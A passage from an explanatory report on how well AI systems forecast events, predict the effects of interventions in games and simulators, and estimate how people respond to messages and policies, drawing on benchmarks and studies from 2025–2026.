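| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' summer lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), whereas they had won three of the first four seasons by significant margins. Four professionals still beat every bot. The near-tie applies only to the strongest bots, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

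AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, the open contest that Liang's bot won. That is weaker evidence, because the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

A tie in accuracy matters a good deal because AI forecasts are so much cheaper. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars.

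### Is the human baseline fair?

Good Judgment, a leading critic of the parity claim, sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its arguments are still worth testing. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that ForecastBench compares steadily improving AI systems with human performance measured in July 2024. Those human forecasters also hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although research on forecasting tournaments has found that teams do better than individuals.

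The age of the snapshot matters less for market questions, because the benchmark measures every forecaster against the price at the time. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had benefited from a favourable mix of confident and uncertain prices. Correcting for the mix changed their lead over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The comparison still assumes that the market was as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because AI systems now trade in these markets, the benchmark understates how good the newer systems are. For dataset questions, the benchmark compares forecasters through a chain of intermediate models, and the institute accepts that this comparison becomes less reliable over time.

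The Metaculus tournament largely meets both objections. Its professionals answered in the same season as the bots, had three days for each question in the spring round, and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. They were a strong human team working in roughly the way that Good Judgment recommends, though not its own superforecasters, and they finished level with the bots. The professionals' large leads on Metaculus, which Good Judgment had cited, had almost disappeared in 2026.

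The objection to the questions themselves is harder to answer. Good Judgment notes that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, could have come from a database, while its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. Neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus includes many questions of that second kind. A four-month contest also cannot show who would be better at forecasting events several years away.

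In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the superforecasters at 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI system at 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had dropped to 75.6 because the average question in the pool had become harder, which shifted the whole scale down. Their forecasts and their lead over the market had not changed.

### Forecasting or copying the price?

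On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, market questions include the market price from about ten days before the deadline. The superforecasters also saw such prices. In 2025, GPT-4.5 mostly repeated the prices it was given. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and half were within half a percentage point of the price. Bastani and colleagues pointed out that copying the price works well because markets are accurate, but reveals little about the model's own ability.

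The institute runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without it. Dominus's figures for August 2026 show how much the price is worth:

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Older market price, as shown with the question | 70.9 |
| The institute's own models, with the older price | 68.1 |
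| The institute's own models, without any price | 51.5 |

These models barely beat a constant guess of 50% when they are not given the market price, and even with it their forecasts are less accurate than the price itself. But they work from a basic prompt and cannot search for news, so the experiment does not show how well a system like Cassi's could forecast without the price.

Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market and found that 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The scoring rule compares entries with the market price on the due date, although Dominus describes the comparison price as the one the forecasters were shown. The due-date price is ten days newer and noticeably more accurate, so a system could match it only by looking it up. The older price is easier to beat, and 69 of the 273 entries on the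 published leaderboard score above it, although some of those will have been lucky.

Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the fresher price. Both would pass if tested on their own, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that they should be tested this way because other people had singled them out in advance. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the beginning, but less convincing for Cassi, whose system the institute had singled out for a high score on the same leaderboard.

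A forecasting system that uses market prices can still add information to them. Alur and colleagues tested their forecaster on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. It did slightly worse than the market price, but a combination of the two did better than the price alone, so the system was not just copying the price. Checking forecasts against the market improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01, so some of its accuracy comes from the traders.

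The Financial Times found less evidence of independent judgment when it tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the system only matched the market, and its written explanations cited market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system had fluctuated below 90%. But this is only one decision, and forecasters who round a likely event up to certainty will look accurate when it happens.

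### Leaked answers and lucky scores

Tests on past events can leak information from after the forecast date. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish two kinds of leak. In the first, the system receives information that nobody could have known on the forecast date, for example from a web page that was updated later. In the second, the model's training data already includes the outcome. Search engines' date filters do not reliably prevent the first kind, because a page can keep its old date after an edit.

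Neither leak can inflate scores on ForecastBench or in the Metaculus tournaments, which ask about events that have not happened yet. Both could inflate scores in re-run tests like the Financial Times's, though that test controlled for what the model might have learned in training. Alur and colleagues built a tool that detects leaked pages. They also ran a live trial on open markets, where their system was highly competitive with the market, though the sample was modest.

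Luck is harder to rule out, because hundreds of systems compete and people notice the winners. If all 527 entries that Dominus tested had been exactly as good as the market, about 13 would have appeared significantly better by chance. For this reason, Dominus corrects for the number of tests, and the institute keeps new systems off the main leaderboard for 50 days. Even after 50 days, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions stay there.

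Trading profits require the same caution. A developer at the startup Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in the market's history. In a market with so many traders, some will make very large gains by luck alone. A smaller but perhaps more informative gain comes from FutureSearch, whose $100,000 portfolio grew 6% over the summer from bets on questions where its AI system's forecast differed from the market price.

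The Metaculus result is the most persuasive of this evidence, because neither leaked answers, nor copying from the professionals, nor lucky selection of the bots can explain it. But its sample is small, with only 99 shared questions in the spring season.

### Accuracy without a causal model

Very little of this accuracy has to come from knowing what causes what. A program can answer the question about riots in the Philippines by counting how often past months exceeded the average of the year before and giving that frequency as its forecast. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, an essay in the newsletter Telling the Future by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes this kind of research as AI's main advantage over people. Preseen's system has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single question, and it can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies that a human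 would have to estimate by intuition.

Recent news can also make a forecast more accurate without causal knowledge. If India and Pakistan have already reported 95 casualties by August, a forecaster can put the chance of reaching 100 well above the base rate without a theory of the conflict. A market price may well reflect traders' causal knowledge, but a system that copies the price does not acquire that knowledge.

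A system that reads the news can stay accurate even while policies change. In the second of the two invented countries, peacekeepers attract armed groups. If the government withdraws them, a forecaster who expects violence to rise will be wrong for a month or two, then read that violence has fallen and adjust. The theorem by Richens and Everitt does not cover such a forecaster, who sees the results of the change before adjusting.

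Many systems explain their forecasts in causal terms. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It cited the number of viruses that cause colds, the time that drug trials take and people's reluctance to use a nasal spray every day. These reasons are sensible, but Xu and colleagues warn that an agent can reach conclusions that its stated steps do not support, so a plausible explanation does not prove that the system used that reasoning.

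According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, before the end of the year. One explanation is that starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly works almost everywhere else but fails when the underlying process is changing fast. Another is that these failures all come from one mistake, since a forecaster who is wrong about the pace of AI progress will be wrong about many questions at once.

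More direct evidence comes from conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, Cassi is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions. But even a perfect conditional forecast can be confounded, like the raw comparison of towns with and without peacekeepers. For example, voters may turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad.

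## Can AI systems predict what would happen if someone acted?

Current AI systems often predict the direction of an action's effect correctly, but they do much worse when the result depends on what other people decide at the same time. Most of the evidence comes from games and simulators. In the real world, as with the towns and their peacekeepers, nobody sees what would have happened under the action not taken, so forecasts about it can't be graded. Experiments can measure average effects, but governments rarely randomize decisions about wars, elections or interest rates.

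### Running the same world twice

In a simulated world, a researcher can save the state of everything, change one thing and run both versions. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) does this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight. A language model receives a report on the game at turn 60, with about 300 lines of text and a set of maps. It then answers questions about later turns, such as whether the Komi civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. To test an intervention, the researchers copy the saved game, make their change and run the copy. They then compare the model's forecast of P(Y | do(X)) with what happens in the copy and give it a Brier score, as they would any other forecast.

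They tried two interventions, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. For scale, the Komi, the strongest civilisation in one of the worlds, had 261 gold. Each model made one forecast without information about the change and one with it. The gain is how much lower the second forecast's squared error was than the first's, with both measured against what happened in the altered world. All nine models improved on average, with gains of 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. These gains are small, since a forecaster who moves from 50% to 55% on an event that then happens gains 0.0475.

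A model might shift its forecasts just because the question contains an "if". To test this, Lee and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a placebo, a condition that changes nothing. Its Brier score changed only from 0.169 to 0.165 (lower is better). When the condition was the real switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, which is worse than always answering 50%.

This result is compatible with gains for every model. Opus 4.5 was not one of the nine, but even a single model could produce both results. The gain compares a model's old and updated forecasts in the same world, while this result compares its scores across two worlds. Suppose a model gives an event a 20% chance, and the event does not happen in the original world. The model scores 0.04. In the republic the event does happen, so the old forecast would score 0.64 there. If the model raises its forecast to 40% on hearing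 the news, it scores 0.36. That is 0.28 better than the old forecast would have scored, but nine times worse than the model's score in the original world.

Another possible explanation is that the news led Opus 4.5 to change forecasts it should have left alone. The score of its old forecasts in the altered world would help tell the two explanations apart, but it is not among the three scores for the placebo test. The test does show that the model reacted to the content of the change and not just to the wording, which is all Lee and colleagues conclude from it. The nine gains show that models reacted in the right direction on average, but not that any model got the size of an effect right. Running each copy only once is a poor test of size because luck affects every game. Lee and colleagues suggest running each starting position many times and scoring forecasts against how often the event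 occurs.

### Hiding the other players' moves

Freeciv's computer opponents follow fixed rules. Human opponents are harder to predict, and *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder. The researchers used records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. The players write their orders in secret, and the orders take effect together. Once all the orders are known, the rules determine the next board exactly. The researchers kept only the 99.7% of games that a rules engine could reproduce without error, so they could also trust the engine to work out what would have happened if players had given different orders.

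The second source was 79 million orders on the prediction market Polymarket. Here a model had to predict whether a price would fall, stay the same or rise over the next hour.

Ni and colleagues posed each problem in two forms. In one, the model saw what everybody was about to do. In the other, it saw only what one player or trader was about to do, as a real decision-maker would. A short formula connects the two:

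P(outcome | my action) = Σ P(others' actions | my action) × P(outcome | everyone's actions)

The sum runs over everything the others might do, and each probability also depends on the history so far. The second-to-last term represents knowledge of other people, and the last represents knowledge of how the world works.

| Predictor | Diplomacy: exact next board, all orders shown | Diplomacy: own orders only | Polymarket: price direction, all orders shown | Polymarket: own orders only |
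|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol, no extra training | 40.5% | 7.5% | 54.6% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on 20,000 examples | 65.1% | 20.8% | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on 320,000 examples | 93.8% | 24.4% | 72.5% | 65.2% |
| Simple baseline | 51.1% | 7.7% | 68.8% | 61.4% |

Qwen3-8B is a small open-weight model, and GPT-6-Sol is an OpenAI model that the researchers ran at low reasoning effort. The Diplomacy baseline assumes that every order in its input succeeds and that all other units stay put. The Polymarket baseline is a conventional statistical model.

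Qwen3-8B learned the rules of Diplomacy almost perfectly when trained on sixteen times as much data, but its score without the other players' orders rose by less than four points. In the phases when armies move and fight, it predicted the exact board 87.7% of the time when given every player's orders and 1.9% of the time when given only one player's. Showing it up to ten earlier phases of the game helped little. In a separate set of games in which players could negotiate, a smaller Qwen model scored 18.3% without a player's messages and 18.2% with them.

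Predicting the exact board is a strict test because one misplaced unit makes the whole prediction wrong. Someone who predicts each of 20 opposing orders with 90% accuracy, and whose errors are independent, will get all 20 right only 12% of the time. Scored unit by unit, Qwen3-8B (with 20,000 examples) falls from 97.7 to 84.3 out of 100 when it can't see the other orders. That is only 2.8 points better than predicting that no unit moves, which scores 81.5. Some of the fall is unavoidable, since even a perfect model of human play could not predict every secret order.

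The drop on Polymarket is smaller because a large order often moves the price by itself. Showing a smaller Qwen model the other traders' orders raised its accuracy by about 22 points when the trader in question did nothing, but by only about one point when that trader placed a large order.

### Orders that nobody gave

A model that predicts recorded games well may still fail on moves that no player made. To test this, Ni and colleagues replaced one player's orders, for instance with random legal ones, and used the game engine to compute the new board. They correctly left the other players' orders unchanged, since those players cannot react until the next phase. The model predicted the board under both the old and the new orders, and the researchers compared the predicted difference with the true one.

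Qwen3-8B scored 77.3 out of 100 on predicting the changes when it could see the other players' orders, and 44.3 when it couldn't. In many cases the new orders made no difference to the board. The model still predicted a difference in 59.6% of those cases when it couldn't see the other players' orders, about twice as often as when it could.

Confounding may explain part of this. In the records, players tend to attack a province when they have reason to think its owner is leaving, so a model trained on those records can learn that attacks and undefended provinces go together. If someone then changes an order to an attack, the model may wrongly infer that the defenders have left. Ni and colleagues suspect that the models infer different opposing orders when the player's own orders change.

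GPT-6-Sol scored higher than Qwen3-8B without the other orders (56.5) but hardly improved with them (57.9). When given them, it also predicted false differences in 83.3% of cases. Some of this is noise, since GPT-6-Sol gave the same answer every time in only 3 of 17 groups when the researchers repeated identical prompts.

Polymarket has no engine that can replay history, so the researchers asked the models what would happen if a trader's orders were reversed and compared the answers with average price movements in the records. The two GPT-6 models got the direction of the response right in 84% and 94% of cases, although they had been poor at forecasting prices. The Qwen models forecast prices better but got the direction right only about half the time. The comparison is observational, so it is weak evidence about true effects. Still, this pattern would be expected if training on records rewards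 good forecasts whether or not they rest on knowledge of what an order does.

### Plans that worked only in the model

These errors matter most when someone uses a model to choose what to do. Ni and colleagues used DipNet, a program that imitates human Diplomacy players, to play ten phases in a language model's simulation of the game. They then replayed its orders in the real game engine and counted the plan as a success if the player finished with no fewer supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than it had at the start.

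In the game as simulated by Qwen3-8B, 82.8% of the plans succeeded, but only 42.2% succeeded when replayed in the real game engine. DipNet succeeded 65.0% of the time when it played directly in the engine, though that comparison is a little unfair to the replayed plans, which could not adapt as the board changed. The overconfidence is harder to excuse, because the opponents were copies of DipNet set to give the same orders whenever they faced the same board. When DipNet also supplied the opponents' orders in the simulated game, the simulated success rate fell to 55.6% and the real one rose to 50.6%, so most of the overconfidence came from predicting the opponents' orders badly.

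Searching through more options made the optimism worse. In another experiment, DipNet proposed up to 32 sets of orders in each movement phase, and a smaller Qwen model, trained on 320,000 examples, picked the one it predicted would yield the most supply centres. As the number of options grew, the chosen option's predicted gain rose but its real gain did not. The more options a planner compares, the more likely it is to pick one that the model overrates. When the same model was given the opponents' orders, ten options were enough for it to choose almost as well as the engine.

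An inaccurate model can still be useful for training players. Ni and colleagues trained new players on the orders from successful games, some real and some imagined. A player trained on 1,000 real and 1,000 imagined games succeeded 53.5% of the time, about as often as one trained on 2,000 real games (54.0%). A player trained only on 2,000 imagined games succeeded 47.5% of the time.

### Unfamiliar events in physical systems

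The effects of an action can be hard to predict for reasons other than how people react. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of simulated data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each of the 37,665 tasks gives the model a history in which someone changed one or more settings and the system responded. The model must then forecast the response to one more change, which either repeats an earlier one or goes beyond anything in the history. The researchers fixed the effect of each setting, so they know the right answer.

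Skill here is the share of error that a model removes compared with repeating the last observed value. Claude Opus 4.8 had 84.8% skill on repeated changes and 50.3% on new ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's skill fell from 84.3% to 42.6%, and that of a simple linear regression fell from 49.0% to slightly below zero.

Results varied widely around the average. When a change involved a single setting, both language models reached about 75% skill, even on unfamiliar values. When five settings changed at once, they reached 19% and 15%. Some of those tasks may be impossible to solve from the history provided. If the history contains only one past event, and five settings changed together in it, a model can't tell which setting had which effect. Ashok and colleagues deliberately included such tasks because real decision-makers face them and would want a forecaster to express uncertainty. More history helped.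 On new changes, Claude's skill rose from 24% with the shortest histories to 58% with the longest.

Every past change in the benchmark was an intervention, so it leaves out confounding, the hardest part of learning causes from records. Ashok and colleagues suggest confounded settings as a possible extension.

### Working out an effect from real data

Social scientists deal with confounding by finding situations in which something other than people's own choices decided who was affected by a policy, or by comparing groups that would have changed in the same way without the policy. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can design such studies. The researchers took 744 published studies of real policies, described each policy and its setting to a model, and scored the model's study design against the published one. To limit how much models could rely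 on memory, the main test used only the 74 studies from 2025.

The best unaided model, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 out of 1. It chose the same statistical method as the published study 49.3% of the time, from five families of methods. In 42 of the 74 studies, the method was difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. A model that always chose this method would have matched the published study 57% of the time, and no unaided model did better. The published choice is not always the only defensible one, so the score may understate the models' competence. Splitting the work between several copies of GPT-5.1 with different roles, including one that criticised the design, raised the total score to 0.665.

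InterveneBench tests whether a model can work out how to find an effect, but it doesn't test whether the model can predict one. Open-ended questions about alternative histories are even harder to grade, because they have no correct answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave six models 220 of these questions, with premises such as a world in which smartphones never caught on. Another language model, GPT-5.4, checked whether each answer kept to the premise and explained how one event would lead to the next. GPT-5.5 did best, with 64.6 out of 100. It scored 72.8 for the coherence of its causal steps on scientific and technical questions, but 57.4 on historical and social ones. These scores measure how well a model explains its answer, and a coherent explanation could still be false.

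### The causal parrots debate

In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether language models had any causal ability. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argued that they had none. Human writing is full of statements about causes, such as that smoking causes cancer. A model that learns which words go together also learns these statements, and it can answer a causal question by repeating one. On this view, a correct answer doesn't show that the model can work out a cause for itself. The paper's experiments suggested that the models of the time were poor even at repeating causal facts.

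Models could have produced some of the newer results by recalling text from their training. Freeciv players have described in writing what a republic does, so a model told about a republic could predict better by remembering a guide. Recall is a poor explanation of the results on *WhatIf-Bench*, where the researchers set the size of each effect themselves and a model had to infer it from the history. Recall also doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B, after training on seven-player Diplomacy, predicted 69.6% of boards exactly in two-player games it had never seen, when given all the orders. Assuming that every order succeeds would have given 53.1%. Training on text does help, though. On the seven-player game, a smaller Qwen model that started with no knowledge of language reached 32.0%, compared with 59.7% for the same design after ordinary training on text.

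In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested for recitation more directly. They asked models to solve a problem, change one of its conditions, and then reverse the change, which should bring back the original answer. On school mathematics problems, most models were right more often than they were consistent, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of memorised answers. On short computer programs, the pattern mostly reversed. They tested only small open models, so the result may not carry over to the best current ones.

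The claim that language models cannot be causal now looks too strong, at least for models that have access to the results of past interventions. But none of these tests shows a model reliably separating cause from correlation in records of what people chose to do, and the results on study design and on changed Diplomacy orders suggest that this is still hard for models.

### The rules or the other players?

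Another experiment by Ni and colleagues separates a model's knowledge of the rules from its ability to predict people. When Qwen3-8B had to predict both the other players' orders and the next board, it got 22.9% of boards exactly right. Passing its predicted orders to the rules engine, so that it no longer needed to know the rules, raised the score only to 23.4%. It had scored 65.1% when it was given the real orders and applied the rules itself. Nearly all of this model's difficulty was therefore in predicting the other players. GPT-6-Sol, which had no special training on the game, struggled with both tasks. Using the engine raised its score from 11.9% to 17.1%, and giving it the real orders instead raised it to 40.5%.

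Outside games, the two kinds of knowledge are harder to separate. In an epidemic, closing schools reduces infections only to the extent that families change whom they meet. For this reason, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* that a model can forecast cases accurately and still be a bad guide to policy. They cite a study in Kenya in which 12% of people reported not wearing masks, while observers found that almost 90% wore none. A model that relied on the self-reports would badly misjudge the effect of a mask rule, even if it represented the spread of the disease perfectly. Causal reasoning about policy therefore includes predicting people's choices, which is probably the larger part of it for most social policies.

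A policymaker, however, needs to predict only the combined effect of people's choices, which may be easier than predicting each person's choice. Fan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *No Note Is an Island*, asked models whether activity in a fact-checking programme on the Chinese social network Weibo would rise, fall or stay about the same after each of five changes to its rules. They determined the correct answers by comparing actual activity with a statistical projection of earlier trends. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 66.7% of the 40 questions correctly, while 12 human forecasters averaged 50.0%. The questions all concern the same five changes, which took place before GPT-6 Astra's release, so the model may have read about some of the results. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, also guided day-by-day simulations of activity, but the simulated paths bore almost no relation to the real ones.

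## Can AI systems predict how people will respond to a message or policy?

AI systems are good at ranking messages and policies by their average effect, and the newest models often estimate the size of that effect fairly closely. They are much worse at predicting how an individual will respond. Companies that sell simulated survey respondents rely on all of these abilities, but showing that a model has one of them is only weak evidence that it has the others.

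Researchers can grade these predictions more easily than forecasts about wars or interest rates, because thousands of randomised experiments have already measured how people respond on average to a message or a benefit.

### From simulated answers to a predicted effect

Suppose a health department wants to know whether a message about heart disease would raise support for a tax on sugary drinks. A researcher can put the question to a language model in four steps:

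1. Describe a person to the model, for example a 52-year-old woman who left school at 18, votes Republican and calls herself moderately conservative.
2. Show the model the message and a survey question with a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and ask how this person would answer.
3. Do the same for hundreds of other invented people, whose mix of ages, education and party loyalties matches the population. Then ask again without the message.
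4. Subtract the average answer without the message from the average answer with it.

If the averages are 3.6 without the message and 3.9 with it, the predicted treatment effect is 0.3 points. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much people's answers vary. If the SD here is 1.5 points, the effect is 0.2 SD.

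A simulated person can answer both with and without the message, and remember neither occasion. The two answers can therefore be compared directly, which was impossible for the towns because no town could both have peacekeepers and lack them. But the difference between the answers measures the message's effect only within the simulation, and an experiment on real people is needed to show whether the effect on them is the same.

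Researchers can also give the model the plan of an experiment and, without simulating people, ask it how large the effect will be.

### Ranking messages

Ashwini Ashokkumar, a psychologist at Harvard, and colleagues published a large test of the simulation method in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 simulate the participants' answers. The German newspaper taz reports in *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* that each simulated participant had an age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook.

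The predicted effects closely tracked the real ones. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed the data that Ashokkumar's team released and report a correlation of 0.81 across the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of effects lined up perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled human forecasts. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that combining the two gave better predictions than either did alone.

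The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain the result, even though the training data may have included accounts of some of the other experiments.

Choosing between similar messages is a harder task. A correlation across many different experiments can be high because the model distinguishes strong treatments from weak ones, even if it cannot predict which of ten reminders to get a flu jab works best. Megastudies, which test many treatments on the same outcome, come closer to measuring that ability. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies. The correlations were lower than in the main archive, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. Part of the drop may come from the setting, since taz describes the megastudies as field experiments, while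 the main archive contained only surveys.

Predicting which message suits which people is harder still. *The AI interviewer*, a paper on language models that conduct interviews, summarises an attempt by Cui and colleagues to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The simulations reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. An advertiser choosing different messages for young and old people needs to predict these interactions. GPT-4 did broadly well across demographic groups in the *Nature* study, but Bickley notes that it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

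Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could be misused to pick out the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination messages could still help someone find the most damaging ones in an existing collection. A filter for requests to write propaganda would miss this, because a request to rank posts looks like ordinary research.

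### Estimating the size of an effect

GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. According to taz, human forecasters exaggerate in the same way.

Doubling every effect doesn't change the ranking or the correlation, but it makes the numbers nearly useless. If a model predicts k times the true effect t, its squared error is

(kt − t)² = (k − 1)² t².

When k is 2, the error is t², the same as always predicting no effect. An overestimate this large can change a health department's decision about whether to run a campaign. If a message costs $1 per person and leads one extra person in 100 to get vaccinated, each extra vaccination costs $100. If a model predicts two in 100, the estimated cost is only $50.

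Shao and colleagues compared GPT-4 with always guessing zero. They counted a prediction as a success if the evidence showed, after allowing for chance error, that it was within 0.2 SD of the human effect. GPT-4 succeeded on 58 of the 156 comparisons, and always guessing zero succeeded on 72. Most human effects in the archive were small (93 of the 156 were not statistically significant), so zero was often close enough. A simulator that a company advertises as "within 0.2 SD of the human result" could therefore be less accurate than always guessing zero.

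However, GPT-4's predictions did contain information about the effects. It succeeded on 16 comparisons where guessing zero failed, whereas a simulator that ignored the messages but had the same amount of random noise would have succeeded on about 1.6. The exaggeration is also easy to correct if it is consistent. Shao and colleagues shrank the predictions for each study by a factor they had estimated from the other studies. GPT-4's mean squared error was 10% lower than that of always guessing zero before this correction, and 66% lower after it.

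Newer models seem to need much less correction. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the plans of economics studies whose results first became public in 2026. Nearly all were randomised trials, though the set also included a study of school phone bans and one of restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. The models saw no results and could not search the web. They forecast the effects directly, without simulated respondents, and Vivalt scored each model only on papers released after its training data ended. The full sample contained 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The most recent part of it, with 862 questions from 21 papers released since May, allows a comparison of all six models:

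| Forecast | Mean squared error (in squared SDs) |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0400 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

With no correction, GPT-6 Astra's error is 47% lower than that of always guessing zero effect. Half its forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the reported effect. For a yes-or-no choice that half of people would make anyway, such as enrolling in a course, 0.053 SD is less than 3 percentage points. Part of the remaining error comes from the trials, because results from a limited number of participants differ from the true effect by chance.

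Astra's forecasts overstated effects only slightly. For each increase of 1 in the forecast, the reported effect rose by 0.86; a twofold overstatement would give about 0.5. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and they did so roughly that often. Effects with wider ranges were harder to predict, so a policymaker can use the ranges to decide where to run a trial.

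The models, the studies and the method all differ from those in *Nature*, so it is unclear which of them made the predicted effect sizes more accurate. Vivalt did not ask economists to forecast the same effects, so the results don't show whether the models beat experts. A few papers with large errors dominate the averages. The models also worked from detailed plans by researchers who had already thought hard about what to measure. Longer plans went with better forecasts, so forecasts for a minister's one-line idea would probably be worse.

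A trial's result also applies to a whole country only if one person's treatment doesn't affect other people's outcomes. If a government offers job training to everyone, the graduates compete for the same jobs, so even a perfect forecast of the trial would overstate the benefit.

### Realistic answers, wrong effects

Companies usually have no experiment against which to check a simulator. They check instead that its answers resemble those of real people, a property known as statistical realism. The weakness of this check is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose that a message raises real support for a policy from 50 to 52 on a scale of 0 to 100, and that two simulators predict the following:

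| | Without the message | With the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| Simulator A | 51 | 50 | −1 |
| Simulator B | 60 | 62 | +2 |

Simulator A is always within 2 points of the real averages, but it wrongly predicts that the message will backfire. Simulator B is 10 points too high both with and without the message, yet it predicts the effect exactly. The error in the predicted effect is the error with the message minus the error without it, so a constant bias cancels out. Most messages change people's responses far less than those responses already differ from person to person, so a simulator can describe a population very well without being any use for predicting a message's effect.

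Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, showed that this happens in practice. They used data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three language models simulated each participant's beliefs, support for climate policies and environmental action. On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, about the same as those of two standard regressions (23 to 24 points). But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions, which had the advantage of being fitted to real answers.

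Choosing the simulator that gives more realistic answers can increase the error in its predicted effects. When Li and Ji showed the models examples of answers from similar people, the simulated answers became more realistic, but the error in the predicted effects grew in 8 of 9 cases. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, the error rose from 8 points to 44. A prompt that told the models to reason from a psychological theory about values and norms reduced the error in 8 of 9 cases, but a company that chose prompts by realism would not consistently have chosen it.

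The largest errors were in predicting what people do. In the real data, people's beliefs about climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with their actions. In GPT-4o-mini's simulation the correlation was 0.39, which overstated how closely actions follow beliefs. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite case, the model's predictions of belief generally moved in the right direction, but its predictions of action followed no consistent pattern. A campaign seeking votes or sales would need accurate predictions of action, which the simulation did not provide.

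All three models were small and are now old, so current ones may have smaller errors. But any model, even one trained for this task, could give realistic answers and still predict effects incorrectly. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies left out of its training, the best model's predictions were 36% closer to the distribution of human answers than before training. Because the training data came from experiments, the model may also have learned about effects, but the 36% figure measures only how closely its answers match people's.

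Supporters of simulation can reply that the best tests no longer rely on simulated answers resembling real ones. Ashokkumar and colleagues compared predicted effects with measured ones, including effects from studies GPT-4 could not have read about, and Vivalt used only results that appeared after the models' training. This answers the objection for the kinds of experiment they tested, but not for a company whose only evidence is that its simulated voters give the same answers as real voters in last year's poll.

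### When simulated people change their minds

A correction factor works only if a model's errors are in the same direction from one study to the next. Two studies from 2026 suggest the direction may vary.

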